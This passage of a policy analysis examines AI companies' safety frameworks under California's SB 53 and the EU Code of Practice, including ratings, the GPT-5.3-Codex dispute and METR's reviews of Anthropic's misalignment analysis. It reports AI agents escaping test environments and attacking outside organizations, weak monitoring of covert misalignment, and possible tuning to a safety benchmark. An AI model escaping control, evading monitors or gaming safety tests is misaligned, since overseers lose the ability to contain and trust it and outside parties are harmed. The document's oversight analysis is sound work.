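The total scores barely changed between July and December 2025. xAI's fell from 18% to 16% and Google's stayed at 20%, so Google's losses were either small or offset by gains elsewhere. Anthropic's also fell, from 35% to 34%, even though its policy dated from May, before either score. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, and the changes in wording are better evidence than the totals.

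Both new versions came out after the final Code of Practice, so their scores are the closest thing to a test of its effect. The scores don't suggest that signing the Code made the public text more exact. But the test is weak, because it covers only two companies and xAI's earlier document was a draft for future models, so xAI could make bold promises without yet having to keep them. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Google, xAI and Meta had all rewritten their frameworks by then, so comparing the old and new ratings on the same criteria would be a better test.

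Zhu covers more revisions, using a fixed set of rules to trace 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies clearly identified only 36% of the material changes, mentioned another 34% in general terms and left out 30%. If general mentions don't count as disclosure, the companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

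These figures don't isolate the effect of the law, since many of the revisions came before it. Zhu used Anthropic's compliance framework only to check whether a promise missing from the RSP had moved there. But the figures give a baseline for the duty to justify changes. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. A company can give a reason for a revision without listing what it changed, and neither California nor the EU requires a full list. Zhu argues that the law should require one.

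### What the companies already covered

A compliance framework should get credit for covering a topic only if voluntary policies had neglected it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provides a baseline from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It lists which of nine elements appeared in the same twelve companies' policies, but doesn't grade how well the companies handled them.

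| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

Most of the headings on California's list were therefore already standard. The same table also shows that a policy can include a heading but have little substance under it. METR found accountability measures in all twelve policies, but SaferAI's median governance score was 20%, and Google scored 12%.

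According to METR, only two of the twelve companies, Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA, covered manipulation or persuasion as a risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since addressed harmful manipulation in documents that follow the Code.

The mapping by Stelling and colleagues covers the Code in more detail. For each measure in the draft, they collected up to five quotations from company documents, and they listed separately the measures with fewer than three. They didn't score companies or judge compliance. Their method can show that a practice had a precedent in the industry, but not that most companies followed it or had promised to. They also worked from a draft, before any compliance framework existed, so the mapping can serve only as a baseline.

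Voluntary policies had also spread quickly before California's law took effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which reviews the science for governments, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. The Australian government's summary of the *Second key update* (2025) to that report adds that "implementation can be mixed", so counting frameworks or the topics they cover can't show whether companies carry them out.

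### The Future of Life Institute's grades for 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. For that area, it used SaferAI's four headings and some of SaferAI's evidence, but not its scores. The institute's staff summarized each company's documents, and a panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

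The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and they didn't use the latest document for every company.

| Company | Documents graded | Legal document left out | Framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 3.2 and the compliance framework of March 2026 | None | B− |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Governance framework, May 2026 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 | None | C |
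| Meta | Version 1.1 and the April 2026 rewrite | None | C− |
| xAI | August 2025 policy | December 2025 version for SB 53 | D |

The review did not include OpenAI's governance framework, which OpenAI had published only six days before the cutoff. The omission matters because one reviewer criticized OpenAI for leaving room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, an exception that appears in the Preparedness Framework but not in the governance framework.

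xAI had replaced its August policy five months before the cutoff, though the December text was mostly the same. The panel called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the policy names nobody with authority to enforce them. Yet those same limits, repeated in the December version, had been enforceable in California since 1 January. The criticism was fair about xAI's internal procedures, but it missed the one change that the law had made.

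The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked "quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". The panel credited Google for adding coverage of internal use, misalignment and manipulation, and Meta for giving more detail on how it identifies risks. It also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for retreating from promises to pause.

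Some of the criticisms are too sweeping. One reviewer faulted Meta for leaving its "thresholds undisclosed", but the staff's summary lists numerical thresholds for cyberattacks, though none for chemical and biological risks. The grades also depend on more than the published frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies with no published framework, got D−, partly because they have safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, scored only slightly better.

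Comparing editions of the index doesn't isolate the effect of the law either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, Anthropic had the best score in every area, and in 2026 it led in five of six. Between the two editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. But the institute's staff used the same OpenAI framework and the same xAI framework in both editions, so something other than the text of those frameworks must have lowered the two companies' grades. Frameworks count for only a sixth of the overall score, so Meta's rewrite of its framework may also have had little to do with its rise.

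### What the index reveals about Anthropic's two documents

The panel gave a single grade, but the staff's summaries allow a rough comparison of Anthropic's two documents. In March 2026, its compliance framework had two tiers for each of four risks, including harmful manipulation and cyber offense. The RSP had no thresholds for those two. The Future of Life Institute's staff described all of the compliance framework's tiers as qualitative and found a quantitative element only in the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. The document written for regulators was therefore broader, but the voluntary policy had the more measurable threshold, even though the call for measurable tiers comes from the Code.

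The panel's praise for Anthropic's governance also rests largely on the RSP. The reviewers mentioned the Responsible Scaling Officer, the outside checks on procedure and the external reviews of Risk Reports, all commitments in that voluntary policy. The staff cited only the RSP on the question of who decides whether to release a model.

The wording that xAI shares with OpenAI seems to come from Anthropic or from a source that all three companies used. In its March 2026 compliance framework, quoted in the summaries, Anthropic wrote that it judges residual risk by the "scale and probability of harm" and by reviewing "risk tiers for each systemic risk category". The passage that OpenAI and xAI share makes the same points and contains the second phrase. Anthropic's text is two months older than OpenAI's, though xAI may still have copied from OpenAI. The overlap is better evidence of boilerplate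 with Anthropic included, because three companies describe how they accept risk in much the same words.

### How a rewrite for regulators could raise a score

SaferAI acknowledges that its criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is effective. A company could score well on thresholds even if it set them too high for a dangerous model ever to reach. Because the four headings count equally, a company could also raise its total without changing its thresholds. If Google had described its committees, auditors and reporting lines well enough to raise its governance score from 12% to 50%, its total would have risen from about 20% to 30%, moving it from fifth place to third with no change to when it holds back a model.

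A framework written around the Code would probably have an advantage. SaferAI notes that its criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, and the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers extracts from the Code and the state laws as background, though not as a marking scheme. The advantage is limited because the criteria also reward firm commitments. Under SaferAI's criteria, OpenAI's governance framework would probably gain points for mentioning harmful manipulation and for its plan for handling incidents, but lose points because it lacks the promise to halt development, for which the Preparedness Framework earned 50%, and doesn't specify who approves a model. The governance framework covers more topics but makes weaker promises, so the two documents could end up with similar totals.

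Scoring a framework's text also leaves out whether anyone can enforce it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the systems of rules around AI on six dimensions, including accountability. It rates the companies' voluntary commitments, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's policies, as "failing" on four of the six and the EU AI Act on none. Under the voluntary system, companies don't have to justify their safety decisions to any outside body, and they can revise their commitments on their own. By this measure, moving a promise into a legally binding document makes it more valuable, even if the wording stays the same.

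Finally, the graders see only what companies publish. SaferAI defends this by arguing that companies should state their commitments publicly, and that any resulting legal exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. By that standard, xAI's June 2026 framework deserves a low score for having no public tiers, even if the version the AI Office holds includes them.

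## What companies did under their frameworks

A framework can score well without affecting the company that wrote it. Since SB 53 took effect, outsiders have accused several developers of breaking their promises, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk analysis, and authorities in California and Europe have started asking questions. Nearly all of this scrutiny concerns voluntary policies or accidents during testing. We know of no case yet of anyone holding a developer to a document it wrote for a regulator.

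### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and it activated the safeguards for that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but applied the rating as a precaution.

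Fortune (2026) listed the safeguards that OpenAI announced: safety training, automated monitoring, a program that gives trusted users access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence. These mostly protect against people misusing the model. But a misaligned model that hacks well could do damage without human help, so a clause that applies at a High cyber rating also calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these additional safeguards.

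OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). There, OpenAI said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

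The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's fuller account and notes that OpenAI acknowledged, on page 29 of the system card, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

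The table shows how much depends on the reading.

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber rating | High cyber rating and long-range autonomy |
| How an outsider can check the trigger | OpenAI announced the rating | No definitive test exists |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

On the first reading, the promise is fairly easy to enforce, because a prosecutor would need to show only that OpenAI gave the model the rating and left out the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, it is close to unenforceable, because the prosecutor would also have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI says it can't definitively measure.

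OpenAI also resolved its doubts in opposite directions. It assumed that the model had High cyber ability without definitive evidence, but concluded that the model lacked autonomy without a definitive test for it. OpenAI can fairly reply that its indirect tests and its experts pointed against autonomy, and the critics haven't shown that the model was dangerous. But the critics have the better argument about timing, because readers can't easily tell a clarification from an exception when a company first explains a general rule in the safety report for the model that would otherwise break it.

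### How the clause could have become law

OpenAI wrote the disputed clause voluntarily. But it had no separate compliance framework in February 2026, so the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. If that was right, the clause became legally binding on 1 January, even though its wording had not changed.

Under SB 53's good-faith exemption, OpenAI's belief in its own reading of the clause might protect its assurance that it had complied. But the exemption doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, so a court would then have had to decide what the clause meant.

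Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI could have changed the clause in January and published its reasons. Its governance framework, published in May, has no equivalent clause, so critics of a similar release today would have much less to cite under SB 53.

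In February, the Attorney General's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. We know of no action by California over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

### The Midas Project's wider record

Gallagher argues that the dispute is part of a pattern in which safety commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised a new evaluation when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model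 was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

Google narrowed this clause in version 3.1 two months later. An outsider would now have more trouble making the same complaint, though the timing doesn't prove that the dispute led to the edit.

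xAI's case is simpler because its August 2025 policy contained a number, the 50% limit on MASK. The coding model that xAI excused from this limit was Grok Code Fast 1, which it released one week after the policy and which scored 71.9%. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act as agents, as coding models do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in just under the limit, at 49%. That could mean that the limit made xAI improve the model, that xAI trained it to do well on this particular test, or that the score was a coincidence.

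The Midas Project collects broken and altered promises, so its record can't show how often companies keep them. A release that a company quietly delayed for safety reasons would not appear there. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after this year's incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces an exchange between Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which Amodei listed costly steps the company had taken, including strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model. These examples suggest that companies sometimes put safety ahead of the release schedule. They are weaker evidence that frameworks make a difference, since a company might have done the same without one.

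OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical cyber level was a better test. In July 2026, after one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into outside systems during testing, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would put Critical safeguards in place before continuing. The head of the Midas Project agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical. Thirteen days later, OpenAI conceded that Astra might have reached that level, and the company paused part of its work on Astra.

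That only partly kept the promise, and OpenAI might have paused after such a serious incident even without one. But because the threshold was written down, critics could ask a precise question that the company had to answer.

### What the companies say about flexibility

Gallagher criticizes Anthropic most sharply, describing its compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, Anthropic now has detailed promises, but only its vague ones can be enforced. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the document was easy to satisfy. Calvin similarly complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

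Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the weaker RSP as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. He also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

Flexibility is a reasonable defense of the RSP, given Anthropic's concern about competitors. It is less convincing for the compliance framework, because SB 53 already lets a company write a precise promise and revise it, with a justification, when circumstances change. The company couldn't revise the promise after breaking it, and vague wording protects the company in that situation.

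Precise promises also have a drawback. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the RSP, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about the same kind of decision, and under every framework discussed here the company itself decides whether its systems have the relevant capabilities.

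### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment analysis

An outside reviewer with access to internal material can test such judgments. Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, which is 186 pages long according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of the automated filters (classifiers) that screen for dangerous requests had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months. Because of the gap, it marked down its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks.

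Anthropic bases the conclusion of the misalignment section in its *Risk Report* (2026) on eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in most situations without the company knowing. It also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests as tests more often than it believes.

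Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

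Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

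The reason for agreeing determines how long the conclusion will hold. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful goals, be able to pursue them covertly, and get past the safeguards. With invented probabilities of 20%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.1% (0.20 × 0.01 × 0.50). If a later model has a 30% chance of being able to act covertly and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 3%. Strong evidence of good goals or reliable monitoring would keep the estimate low as models improve, but METR found the evidence for both inadequate.

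METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had written out its argument in separate steps, so a reviewer could accept one and reject another. A promise to keep risk within "acceptable levels" has no such steps to examine. Still, METR could say only that the evidence was too thin to support confidence. It could not measure the risk itself. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science isn't yet advanced enough for the audits people are discussing.

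### What more access bought

METR also reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk from automated research, in which models speed up the development of their successors or other science. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated this risk very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

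METR received a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One week before 15 July, Anthropic had made its AI research threshold harder to cross.

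The wider access came with heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. The November assessment therefore drew on much more access than the October review, but readers have to take more of it on trust, whereas they can follow most of the reasoning in the October review.

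Anthropic copied the RSP's wording into its compliance framework on 24 July, so a finding that a model had crossed the AI research threshold might now matter legally too. But if Gallagher is right that the tiers in the compliance framework carry no binding safeguards, California would have little to enforce.

METR reviewed the Risk Reports with Anthropic's cooperation. We know of no comparable outside review of a compliance framework or of the risk assessments that developers send to regulators. Officials in California and the EU keep most of what they receive confidential. Illinois will require audits, but the auditors will mainly check whether a company did what it promised, so a company with a poor risk analysis and modest promises could pass.

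### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Governments can demand material that a company would rather not share. On 3 August 2026, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At the end of that month, his office announced a subpoena and said that the state was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with its laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta told an audience that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*,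 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, the company ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

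The complaint's first page cites two statutes, California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices of any kind, so a breach of SB 53 could form part of the case. But the older laws may fit better, because SB 53 generally treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify.

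Putting ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, separate from the compliance framework, protects a company only from SB 53's fine for breaking them. California now alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards, and it relies on laws that apply regardless of which document contains a promise. If the state wins on that point, a voluntary policy could acquire legal force even though it isn't a compliance framework. Moving a promise out of the compliance framework would then protect a company less than its lawyers may have assumed, and they might advise it to promise less everywhere.

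The lawsuit also shows how little a regulator may learn from a company that resists. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The public has learned even less through SB 53, because the state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents isn't due until 2027.

In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

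### The EU's inquiries

Anthropic disclosed that during tests its Claude model had also reached the internet and attacked three organizations. In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their incidents, including whether these had affected any organization in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

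These proceedings could become the first real test of a framework written for the Code. Both companies signed the Code, whose rule on acceptable risk covers development as well as release. The AI Office can compare their unredacted frameworks with what happened. The Commission would have a much easier case if either company's framework promised secure test environments in specific terms than if it promised "appropriate" ones.

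But the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October. Signing the Code probably can't give the Commission powers that the Act withholds. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission may be unable to fine either company for them, even if its own framework covers the danger in detail.
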